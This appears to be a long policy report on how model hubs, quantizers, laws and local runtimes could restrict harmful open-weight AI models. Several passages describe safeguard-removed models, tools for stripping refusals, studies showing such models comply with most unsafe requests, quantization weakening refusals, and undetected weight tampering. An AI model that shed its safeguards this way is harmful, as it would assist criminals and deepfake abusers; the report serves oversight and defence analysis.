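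Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which supports the finding about its abilities. If simple techniques usually get past the original model's safeguards, removing altered versions from a hub restricts users less than it seems to.

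People who want hubs to act argue that hubs make models without safeguards too easy to get. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering the result to everyone is different. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called these models "certainly problematic". Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards and regards them as censorship, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely produces "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped lay the groundwork for such tools, said he felt "a bit torn".

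Defenders have a strong practical argument against removing open models, since a closed model's refusal delayed Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in on its own systems. An article on Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to improve their defences instead. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in more than a month of open release. This is weak evidence of safety, because a month is a short time and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

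A low refusal rate alone seems a poor reason to remove a model, because a security team and a criminal may want the same file. Advertising a model for attacks is a better reason, and a hub needs little evidence to establish it. But an uploader can delete the advertisement and keep the model, so a hub that acts only on marketing will mostly change how people describe their uploads. To do more, the hub would have to test what models can do and gate the most capable ones, properly vetting anyone who requests access.

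### How concentrated downloads are

A hub with a small staff could review the most popular models first, because downloads are concentrated in relatively few models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses Hugging Face's internal logs, which count at most one download per user per model per day. The paper excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of 1.88 million models but 97.6% of all downloads. It then took the 200 most popular models of each week from June 2020 to August 2025. These came to 2,875 different models and accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

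Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is one account's share of downloads, as a fraction. H is 1 if a single account has every download, and 1 ÷ H is the number of equal-sized accounts that would give the same H. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the ten most popular accounts drew 53.4% of downloads. Their squared shares add up to 0.046, and the remaining accounts can add at most about 0.010, so H is roughly 0.05, equivalent to about 20 equal accounts. The ten most popular models drew only 13.2% of downloads, and the same calculation using each model's share gives an H below 0.01, equivalent to more than 100 equal models.

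A hub's 20 busiest uploaders account for over half of new-model downloads, so the hub can affect more downloads by agreeing on rules with those accounts than by making decisions about individual model pages.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. The share from developers outside the top 20 later grew from about a fifth to more than half, although downloads began to grow more concentrated again in 2025.

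This is weak evidence about the models a regulator is likely to worry about, because popular models are mostly ordinary ones. A deepfake model of one private person may have 30 downloads and still do serious harm. About a million models fall below the 200-download cut-off, and nobody is likely to check them by hand. The study traced derivatives back to their originals through the parent model that each uploader had listed. A hub could use the same links to find descendants of a model it has removed, though an uploader can leave that field blank to hide a model's origin.

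### Other hubs, mirrors and peer-to-peer sharing

After Hugging Face removes a model, users can look for it on another hub, such as ModelScope, or on a mirror (a server that holds copies of another site's files). They can also use peer-to-peer sharing, in which people's computers send pieces of a file directly to each other.

China has blocked Hugging Face since at least autumn 2023, when the company confirmed the block and called it "regrettable", as 404 Media reported. Chinese companies have kept publishing models there, which the rest of the world can still download. Models from developers based in China made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2026, the largest share of any country, according to *American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026). This figure does not measure how many people in China still reach the site.

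Users in China can turn to ModelScope, a hub that operates under Chinese law. A national block can therefore steer a country's users towards a hub that its government can supervise, with little effect on which popular models they can get. China's example probably overstates how easily others could cope with losing access to a hub, because it has companies large enough to build and fill a replacement. A few hundred people who want a banned deepfake model lack those resources.

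Peer-to-peer networks have no central operator that can delete a file. Meta limited its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, but people soon shared it on BitTorrent, one such network, to get around the restriction. Shoggoth, a hub built on similar technology, launched that year specifically to prevent moderation. Peer-to-peer sharing is less convenient, because users must find a link, trust that the file is genuine, and hope that somebody with a copy is online. Popular models survive well this way, but obscure ones may disappear.

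Some hubs may refuse to moderate. Gorwa and Veale expect governments and campaigners to pressure the services those hubs rely on, such as payment companies, advertising networks and web infrastructure. This could drive a hub off the open web, and only determined users would follow it.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, may soon control Hugging Face, the largest hub. It agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.9 billion, promised to keep it open, and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The department has not announced any finding.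 It was already investigating how Nvidia sells chips and invests in other companies.

A hub's owner could also use every tool in this section for commercial purposes. An owner that makes chips and models could rank its own models higher, offer one-click deployment only for models that run well on its hardware, or gate a competitor's release and call it a safety measure. Outsiders would struggle to tell commercial decisions from safety decisions while the hub keeps its decisions about visibility private. If the hub published a log of every restriction, with reasons, such abuse would be easier to spot.

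On the other hand, Nvidia could easily pay for the reviewers and testing that Hugging Face seems to lack. It would also be a much larger target for governments that want a model removed. Because Hugging Face employs llama.cpp's founding team, buying the company would give one American chip maker influence over both the main place people get open models and the software many of them use to run those models.

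## Using the law to make a hub act

Hugging Face's rules allow it to remove almost any model but do not require it to. If it does not act on a report, the person who filed it needs a law that imposes legal consequences for ignoring it. Under most of the relevant laws, a host is not liable for what its users upload if it removes unlawful material once it knows about it. The complainant therefore has to point to something unlawful, and few laws make a set of weights unlawful in itself.

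| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | The hub's deadline | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Anyone | Where the file is and why it is illegal | No fixed number of hours | Harmful models that are legal |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | That a developer failed in its duties | None for a hub that only hosts | Most hubs and small models |
| US copyright notice | The copyright owner or an agent | That the file infringes a particular work | "Expeditiously" | Every harm except infringement |
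| US Take It Down Act | The person in the image or a representative | That an intimate image appeared without consent | 48 hours | The model that made the image |
| UK image-generator offences | Police and prosecutors | That someone made, adapted or supplied a model for a banned use | "Promptly", once the hub knows | Ordinary general-purpose models |
| Model licence | The licensor | That someone broke the terms | None | Models with permissive licences |

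### Notices under the EU Digital Services Act

For someone in the EU, the cheapest first step is a notice under the Digital Services Act, which covers any hub that offers its service there, wherever the company is based. Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content electronically. The sender gives the exact web address, explains why the content is illegal, adds a name and email address, and confirms that they believe in good faith that the notice is accurate. People reporting child sexual abuse material can leave out their names.

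Under Article 6, a hub loses its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and fails to remove it quickly. A well-prepared notice can establish that knowledge, but only if a diligent host could see the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A notice about a model whose title advertises child abuse images would probably meet that standard. A claim that a large language model has memorised a novel may not, because the hub would have to run tests and then decide a disputed point of law.

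The hub must tell the sender without undue delay what it decided. If it removes the model or makes it harder to find, it must also give the uploader its reasons. Either side can then use the hub's complaints system for at least six months, or go to an out-of-court dispute body whose decisions are not binding. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover do not have to offer these appeals, so a hub as small as Civitai was in 2023 could skip them. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, though a regulator is more likely to pursue a hub with a broken reporting system than one that misjudged a single model.

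Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor uploads, so a complainant who finds the same model at a new address usually has to send a new notice. But national courts may order a host to remove identical copies of content they have found illegal, as the EU's top court held in a 2019 case against Facebook.

Gorwa and Veale argued that both platform law and AI law overlooked hubs, leaving them to operate without clear legal guidance. That has been less true since the Digital Services Act came fully into force in February 2024. But the Act relies on other laws to define what is illegal, and a language model with its safeguards removed may break none of them, even if it greatly worries a regulator.

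### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model and puts it on the market under their own name. Developers of open-weight models can skip most of the technical paperwork if their licence lets people freely use, change and share the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

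The exemption disappears for models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect them from theft. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb for the total is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 27 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 4.9 × 10²⁴ calculations, or about half the threshold. The strictest duties therefore probably don't apply to most models that fit on a laptop, although the Commission can extend them to a model below the threshold by designating it.

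A hub that only stores other people's models seems to have no duties under these rules. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat the developer who uploads a model to a repository as its provider, and the Act's duties for distributors apply to finished AI systems, not to models alone. A hub that offers a working app under its own name would have a weaker argument that it has no duties.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider could comply by deleting the model's page on the hub, but derivatives in other people's accounts and copies on users' disks would remain.

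### US copyright notices and the LLaMA leak

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act gives complainants a faster option. The owner of a work or an agent sends the host a signed notice identifying the work and the infringing file. The sender must declare, under penalty of perjury, that they have the owner's authority. A host that removes the file promptly is protected from a damages claim.

The uploader can reply with a counter-notice. The hub must then restore the file after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant has gone to court. This procedure gives the hub good reason to remove the file first and leave the uploader and complainant to settle the dispute. It also makes copyright claims attractive to people whose main complaint is about something else.

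After its first LLaMA model leaked, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice in March 2023 against a project that helped people download the weights, and GitHub took the project down. The notice made the weights a little harder to find but could not remove the copies already on BitTorrent. By July, Meta was offering the weights of Llama 2 to the public under its own licence.

No court decided whether Meta had a copyright to enforce. American law protects works with a human author, whereas an automated process sets a model's weights. A developer can argue that its staff made creative choices about data and design, but an uploader could contest this. A musician or novelist whose work a model has memorised can more easily prove copyright ownership, but must also show that the weights contain a copy of the work.

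### Section 230 and the Take It Down Act

An American with no copyright claim could sue the hub for negligence or defamation, for example. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act blocks most such cases by barring courts from treating a host as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. An uploaded model probably counts as such information, though the law dates from 1996 and its drafters had web forums in mind. The section also protects hosts that remove material in good faith, so an uploader has little chance of winning a suit over a takedown.

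Section 230 immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, and a hub's own conduct can weaken it. If the hub runs a model demo on its servers, a claimant can argue that the hub helped create the output. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's own recommendations, so promoting a model in a trending list may be riskier than just storing it. Where none of these limits applies, the hub can ignore a complaint indefinitely. Proposals to hold American hosts liable for Chinese models would narrow the protection.

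The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, sets the clearest deadline. Since May 2026, platforms built around user-generated content have had to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

A woman who finds a fake nude of herself in a Civitai model's gallery can use the Act to get the picture removed. But the model remains available, and anyone who downloads it can make another fake. The Act applies more clearly to Civitai than to Hugging Face, which a lawyer could describe as a software repository rather than a forum for user content.

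### UK offences that cover the model itself

Britain has gone further by making some models illegal. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "CSA image-generator", a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. "Thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so it covers model weights. The maximum sentence is five years.

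The offence in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* was not yet in force on 28 July 2026, when the official text still labelled it "prospective". Section 255 brought some provisions into force automatically, either when the Act passed or two months later, but section 72 is not one of them. It needs regulations from the Secretary of State to bring it into force, so anyone planning to rely on it should check whether the government has since made them.

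The law poses little risk to ordinary developers. The government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the target is offenders who optimise existing models, for instance by training them on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child. It also mentions an anonymous webpage with links to models of 128 named victims. People who trade models through such pages may never upload them to a mainstream hub.

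Under section 72's exemption for internet services, a hub does not commit the offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was at the time of upload and, on finding out, promptly removed it or disabled access. The Act does not define "promptly". On a literal reading, a hub that only suspects what a file is keeps the exemption, which gives it little reason to search. But a hub that leaves a model up after receiving a specific, well-evidenced report could be prosecuted for possessing or supplying it, as could managers who agreed to keep it.

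A sister offence has been in force since 29 June 2026. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images of people. The maximum sentence is three years, and hosts get the same exemption. Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would conclude that the supplier offered the model for that use, but they do not have to prove what the supplier was thinking. The explicit filenames that journalists found on Hugging Face would be strong evidence.

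A developer has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable steps to stop people using the model on anyone without consent. It is hard to predict what a court would expect of someone who publishes open weights and cannot supervise their use afterwards. Training-data filters and gating would presumably count. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police non-binding guidance on the offence in October.

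The two offences differ in how they treat people who already have the file. Possessing a CSA image-generator will be a crime once section 72 starts, so people could be prosecuted for copies the police find on their personal devices. Section 99 does not cover possession, so someone who saved a "nudifying" model before a hub removed it commits no offence under that section by keeping it.

Both offences also apply to British citizens and companies acting abroad, but an American hub with no British staff is hard to prosecute. It may block British users rather than comply, as Civitai did in July 2025, citing the burden of complying with the Online Safety Act. The 2026 Act adds to that burden with a 48-hour takedown duty for intimate images and personal criminal liability for people who fail to comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026).

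### Whether weights are a copy of their training data

Copyright could reach far more models than these criminal laws, depending on whether courts decide that weights contain copies of the works used in training. If weights contain a copy of a song, a hub that stores the model is storing the song, and each download makes another copy, so the songwriter can send the hub a notice about the model. If weights are only statistics learned from the song, the songwriter has to wait for the model to produce the lyrics, which normally happens on a user's own machine or a hosted provider's servers. Two European courts gave different answers within a week in November 2025.

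The British case concerned Stable Diffusion, an open image model from Stability AI. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the model was trained in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It continued with a claim about importing and distributing an "infringing copy". In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), the High Court judge Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible but rejected the claim, because the weights did not contain Getty's photographs.

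The ruling should still worry hubs because, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge thought that offering weights for download in the UK, followed by actual downloads there, amounted to importing them. If a later court decides that some weights are infringing copies, having servers abroad would not by itself protect a foreign hub from liability, though the claimant would still have to show that the hub knew or had reason to know about the infringement.

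Getty has permission to appeal, and the judge who granted it warned of "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty argues that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy of a work. It says that making the weights would have been infringement if it had happened in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). If this argument succeeds, a model could be unlawful because of how its developer trained it, even if it has memorised nothing.

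In Germany, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, won a lawsuit against OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could repeat. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the model's parameters, regardless of how memorisation works in detail. The court considered it important that ChatGPT produced the lyrics without deceptive prompting. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025) explains that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI because it covers copying works to assemble a training set but not training the model itself.

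The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists OpenAI's appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court. The models were closed, so OpenAI controls every copy and can retrain or filter them. A hub that hosts an open model can only remove the file or block access to it.

The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The Munich court had evidence that a simple request made the model reproduce the protected text, whereas the London claim did not depend on the model storing any photographs. Even if the German ruling survives, a rights holder would have to show that a particular model has memorised a particular work. A heavily compressed copy of a model may no longer contain the passage, so evidence about the original does not necessarily apply to every derivative.

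American courts have not settled whether a model's weights are copies of the works it was trained on. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a case brought by authors, the judge did not consider this question and treated memorisation only as something that might hurt book sales, as Taylor Wessing notes. An adviser to the EU's top court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such liability would be much less useful against a hub that only stores a model than against a company that runs one.

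### Licences

A developer can also set conditions on how people use its model. The licence for the early versions of Stable Diffusion forbids users to exploit minors, spread false information to harm others, or give medical advice. Anyone who shares a derivative must pass on the same restrictions. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but the developer cannot cut off someone who runs the model offline.

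Normally only the licensor can enforce these terms, so a deepfake victim, who is not a party to the licence, has to persuade the developer or the hub to act. The developer can send the hub a copyright notice saying that the uploader has lost permission to share the model, but this works only if copyright protects the weights. Otherwise the licence is just a contract, and it may not bind someone who got the file from a friend and never agreed to the terms. Gating downloads is therefore legally useful even when it barely slows anyone down, because it records who accepted the terms.

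Using a model for crime does not breach permissive licences, such as those of Qwen4-35B-A3B and GLM-5.3, so those licences cannot be used to make a hub act.

Licence labels on hubs are also unreliable. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% and got it wrong in over 50% of cases. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced 1.6 million models into software projects and found that 35.5% of the moves from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. A complainant should rely on the licence that came with the original model, since the label on a derivative may be missing or wrong.

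An unclear licence can lead a hub to restrict a model even when no one has complained. In June 2024, Civitai temporarily banned models based on Stable Diffusion 3 because it was unsure how much control the licence gave Stability AI over users' derivatives. Stability AI revised the licence the following month.

### An example: a German publisher and an American hub

Suppose a music publisher in Munich finds an open model on an American hub that recites one of its songs. Someone has further trained the model on lyrics and uploaded it under a permissive licence. The publisher could proceed as follows:

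1. It asks the model for the song by title, in plain words, and saves the answer along with the exact version of the file. A simple request makes better evidence than an elaborate one, given the Munich court's reasoning.
2. It sends a notice under the Digital Services Act with the file's address, proof that it owns the rights, the saved answer and a reference to the GEMA ruling.
3. The hub decides. It can remove the model everywhere, block it only in Germany, or refuse because the ruling is under appeal and the illegality is not obvious.
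4. If the hub refuses, the publisher can appeal within the hub, complain to the national regulator, or ask a German court for an injunction. A hub without an EU office must appoint a legal representative in a member state, which gives the regulator someone to contact. Enforcing a German judgment in the United States is slower and less certain.
5. The publisher can also send an American copyright notice on the first day, using the same evidence.

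The American notice will probably work first, because the hub risks a damages claim if it refuses and loses almost nothing by removing one user's file. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, though, the publisher has about two weeks to sue in the United States, where it would have to persuade a court that the weights contain a copy of the song. Many publishers would give up at that point, and the hub would restore the model.

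If the uploader doesn't respond, the page stays down. But if 12 other people have posted quantized copies, the publisher has to find and test each copy and list its address, then repeat the process for any other hub that has the model.

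## Reaching quantized copies and the people who make them

The Munich publisher may have to pursue a dozen quantized copies because most people who run models at home don't use the developer's own file. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, which need less memory. Many come as GGUF files, which the developer may not have published.

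### Who makes the copies

Many of the busiest quantizers seem to be volunteers working alone. *PRISM* (2026) used GGUF copies of seven models. Six came from the accounts bartowski, mradermacher and QuantFactory, and one came from the model's developer, Qwen. Companies such as Unsloth and Ollama also make copies, and Ollama fills its own library with conversions. Hugging Face hosts gguf-my-repo, an online service that converts models automatically. The *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025) mentions it as a simpler alternative to running the conversion script.

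A quantizer with early access, as Unsloth had for Qwen4, can have copies ready when the model comes out. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025, *Future Internet*) found waves of uploads of safeguard-removed models after major releases such as Llama 2 and Mistral. The study counts uploads by month, so it can't show whether a typical copy appears hours or weeks after a release.

### How much of the demand they serve

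Quantized models accounted for 1.1% of downloads of popular models on Hugging Face in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in the first eight months of 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. The repackagers lmstudio-community, comfy (which repackages image and video models) and mlx-community (which converts models for Apple computers) together drew about 24% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

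Not all repackaging involves quantization, which explains some of the gap between 12% and 24%. About 23% of popular-model downloads in 2025 were for models that classify or index text, most of which are small enough to run without quantization. The 12.2% figure therefore probably understates how much home users of chat models rely on quantizers. It also leaves out everyone who downloads from Ollama's library, which is not on Hugging Face.

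Over the whole period from 2020, other derivatives account for a larger share of downloads than quantized copies. The paper attributes 21% of popular-model downloads to supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), 16% to continued pretraining and 4% to quantization. About 7% went to models that people had altered at least twice. People can also build on quantized copies. *GSQ* (2026), for example, improves Unsloth's GGUF files without changing the format.

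Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safeguards. By September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories, with 43 million recorded downloads. That total is modest, since one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38 million. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of the 8,608 may be fairly harmless.

At least 53.5% of the repositories contained GGUF files, which suggests their makers intended them for home users. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the altered models on 50 unsafe requests, and they complied with 80% on average, compared with 19% for five unaltered models. The second most compliant model was a 5-bit GGUF copy, so shrinking a safeguard-removed model does not reliably restore its refusals.

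Most downloads went to a few of the 1,303 accounts. The top five drew 60.6% and the top 20 drew 85.8%. The account mradermacher alone drew 21.5%, across 1,593 repositories.

The study probably underestimates quantized copies' share of downloads. Repositories labelled as quantized made up 47.5% of the total but only 10.1% of downloads, and Sokhansanj concludes that people mostly use the full-precision versions. But mradermacher, which appears to publish mainly quantized copies, has twice that 10.1% share of downloads. All seven of its models in the study's test were GGUF files. Sokhansanj inferred quantization from labels and counted anything unlabelled as full precision, which would miss unlabelled quantized copies.

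### Finding the copies of a removed model

A hub can block exact copies of a removed file by storing the file's hash, a short code computed from every byte. A quantized copy has a different hash because nearly all its weights have changed, and one parent model can have dozens of quantized copies at different sizes.

Two honest people who convert the same model using the same steps may still get different files. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) converted one model on an Apple computer and on a Linux machine. The files differed in three of the four formats they tried, because the two builds of llama.cpp rounded intermediate results differently. Changing one compiler setting made all four match, with no measurable loss of quality, but llama.cpp had not made that setting the default by September 2026.

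Comparing the weights inside the files identifies copies somewhat better than comparing whole files. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) found the same quantized model in Ollama's library and, under other names, in three Hugging Face uploads. File hashes identified two of the three. The third had the same weights but different metadata, so only comparing the weights revealed it.

A hub could also make its own quantized copies of a banned model and look for uploads with matching weights. Patodiya rebuilt four of Ollama's files from the original model and matched every block of weights. But many quantizers use a calibration file, made by running the model on sample text to find which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one publisher's calibration file from the same text and got slightly different numbers, enough to change 141 of the 335 blocks in the quantized model. So the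 hub would catch copies made without a calibration file but miss many of those made with one.

Checking for close matches instead of exact ones should catch more copies, since quantized weights are meant to be close to the originals. The hub would have to unpack and compare every upload, which takes far more computation than looking up a hash. A person would also need to decide how similar an upload must be to count as a match, because a legitimate fine-tuned model may resemble the same parent.

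### What the model tree can trace

Hugging Face's model tree avoids the matching problem by relying on uploaders to name the parent model. A model's page lists the derivatives that uploaders have linked to it this way, so the list is only as reliable as what they report.

Stalnaker's *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* examined 760,460 models in July 2024 and found 274,104 links between parent models and their derivatives. It could not identify the parent an uploader had named in 2,501 cases, and uploaders had listed 675 models as their own parents. Another 16,477 entries gave the parent's name without its owner, which may not be enough to identify the parent, since 39 other models had the same name as the popular roberta-base.

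These errors look more like carelessness than deceit. If a programmer lists the wrong component in ordinary software, the program may not install, so somebody fixes the list. A model with the wrong parent on its page still runs, so the error can go unnoticed. Uploaders can also leave the parent out on purpose, so a moderator who relies on the tree will find honest uploaders' copies but miss the deliberately hidden ones, which are the most important to find.

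### What quantizers could do

The most direct approach is to ask the people who make quantized copies not to convert certain models. A volunteer could easily refuse a model that its maker advertises for crime, but wouldn't have time to assess all the others. At an hour per model, reviewing mradermacher's 1,593 repositories in Sokhansanj's data would take one person about 40 working weeks. It would be much more practical for Hugging Face to keep a shared list of models to refuse, which it could also apply to gguf-my-repo.

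Quantizers could also keep licence and safety information in the file's GGUF metadata, so that it stays with the file when someone copies it, unlike a warning on a hub page. Stalnaker found that the licence differed between parent and derivative in 24% of pairs, and in nearly a third of those the derivative had dropped it entirely. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires derivatives' names to begin with "llama3", but only 14% of the models listed under that licence complied.

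Careful metadata helps users as well as regulators. Patodiya tested two files that lacked a chat template, which sets how the runtime formats a conversation. They solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks, compared with 98 and 101 once they had the right template.

Recording a copy's parent model reliably would take almost no effort. Hugging Face gives every model a permanent identifier, but Stalnaker never saw an uploader use one to name a parent. References by name break when owners rename their models, as happened with 596 models in the data. If the upload form filled in the identifier automatically, it would prevent most honest mistakes.

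Signing is more complicated. A developer's signature covers the original weights and says nothing about a file someone else made from them. A quantizer can sign the converted file, which proves who published it but leaves open which model it came from and whether anyone tampered with it along the way. Liu and Tsai therefore propose that quantizers sign a manifest, a list of everything that went into the conversion:

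- the hash of the source weights
- the exact recipe, including how many bits each block of weights gets
- the calibration file, identified by its hash
- the software version and build settings
- the other parts of the file, such as the chat template

Other people could then repeat the conversion and publish whether they got the same result. Liu and Tsai checked 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough detail to repeat the conversion. With the missing details supplied, they reproduced the weights in seven of eight files from four repositories, so the obstacle is mostly poor record-keeping.

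A signed manifest would help a hub trace copies made by quantizers who cooperate, but it would not stop anyone from running an unsigned file. It also would not reveal a flaw in the original model, since a faithful conversion of a malicious model produces a valid manifest.

Quantizers could also agree to remove their copies when the parent model is removed. This makes sense if the parent was illegal or dangerous, because the copy usually has the same problem. It makes less sense as an automatic rule, because a developer may delete an old model for commercial reasons, and a licence such as Apache 2.0 lets other people keep sharing it. The hub should pass on the reason for the removal, so that quantizers know whether it applies to their copies.

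### Why users have reason to prefer known publishers

A quantized copy does not always behave like the original model, and users can't tell by looking at the file. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized copies of six models with higher-precision versions. In nine copies, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while automatic quality scores held up, so someone who tested only answer quality would have approved all nine.

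Seven of the nine were in AWQ and GPTQ, formats designed for graphics cards. GGUF copies at 4 bits or more did much better. Their refusal rates changed by less than three points, though one of the six common 4-bit copies still failed Kadadekar's wider checks. AI models judged the answers in this study, and the largest model tested had about 7 billion parameters.

Kaya found changes in both directions. After 4-bit conversion, one small model became more likely to continue a harmful answer that the tester had begun. Another complied with 34.8% of prompts designed to bypass its refusals, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests that were worded similarly. A third showed no significant change. The first two models showed no change in llama.cpp's common 4-bit format, which fits Kadadekar's results for GGUF.

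To find out why, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors, keeping them the same size but putting them in different places. The shuffled versions had almost no effect on average. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of errors in a file, so a good result for one 4-bit copy doesn't carry over to a different build of the same model. Kaya recommends comparing each build with its original.

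Some copies barely work. Patodiya tested 305 files in Ollama's official library and found seven, all heavily compressed versions of small models, that solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five of them and found that they were exact conversions, so a perfect manifest would not have exposed the problem, but a test of about 30 seconds did. Ollama was still serving those five files unchanged in October, two months later.

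Deliberate tampering is harder to spot. Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly altering the weights for a single word, and none of their three statistical checks caught the change. An established quantizer has a reputation to lose and many users who may notice a fault, so choosing a familiar name is sensible when nobody has tested the file. Ollama's library is about as official as these sources get. But a familiar name doesn't guarantee a good copy. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that Unsloth's 4-bit copy of one small Llama model had lost some of its ability to define words, unlike the other 4-bit copies of models that size or larger.

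### How much leverage this gives quantizers

If the best-known quantizers declined to quantize a model, its users would have to trust a stranger's file or make their own. Making one is fairly easy. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) describes converting a 16 GB model into 13 formats with llama.cpp's public tool, using only ordinary processors. The machine was a large server, but Liu and Tsai did similar conversions on an Apple M4.

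A refusal would have more effect on people whose devices have very little memory and on people who want to run very large models. On such small devices, the quantizer's skill matters. Patodiya's plain 2-bit copy of one coding model solved none of the 164 tasks, while calibrated copies solved 106 to 113. The plain conversion worked well at 4 bits, so laptop owners would lose little from a refusal. For a very large model like GLM-5.3, anyone converting it from 16-bit weights would first have to download about 640 GB.

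The concentration of downloads in Sokhansanj's data gives a rough upper limit on how much refusals by the largest accounts could reduce use. Suppose the top five accounts all refused a new safeguard-removed model before anyone had a copy, and assume their 60.6% of downloads represents the same share of users. Use would fall by 18% if 70% of those users found the model elsewhere, and by 3% if 95% did. The 3% figure seems more realistic while other copies are easy to find on the same hub. Some of the top accounts also create altered models themselves and are unlikely to cooperate.

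Pressure on individual quantizers is unlikely to have a lasting effect either. TheBloke, an account that made many of the most popular early conversions, has become much less active, and other accounts now supply the copies. Many quantizers are anonymous, which makes them hard to sue or regulate. A regulator would do better to work through Hugging Face, which hosts the files and can set the same conditions for every quantizer, including new ones.

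## Acting through local runtimes

A hub cannot take a model away from someone who has already downloaded it. But a GGUF file can't be used until a runtime loads it, so a runtime update could in principle block the model. Hugging Face now employs the core developers of llama.cpp, which gives a government a specific company to ask for such an update. Whether the request would have any effect depends on how the main runtimes are connected and how easily people can do without the official versions.

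### How llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio fit together

Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023 to run Meta's first LLaMA model on a MacBook. Willison (2026) quotes the original notes, in which Gerganov described the program as "hacked in an evening" and said he wasn't sure it worked correctly. It used 4-bit weights and ran on an ordinary processor, while Meta's code was written for an expensive Nvidia graphics card.

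Llama.cpp is mainly an engine, which many people use only through another program. Ollama wraps it in a background server that other apps on the computer can send requests to, and provides short commands and a library of ready-made models. LM Studio puts the same engine in a desktop app where users can search for models, download them and chat with them.

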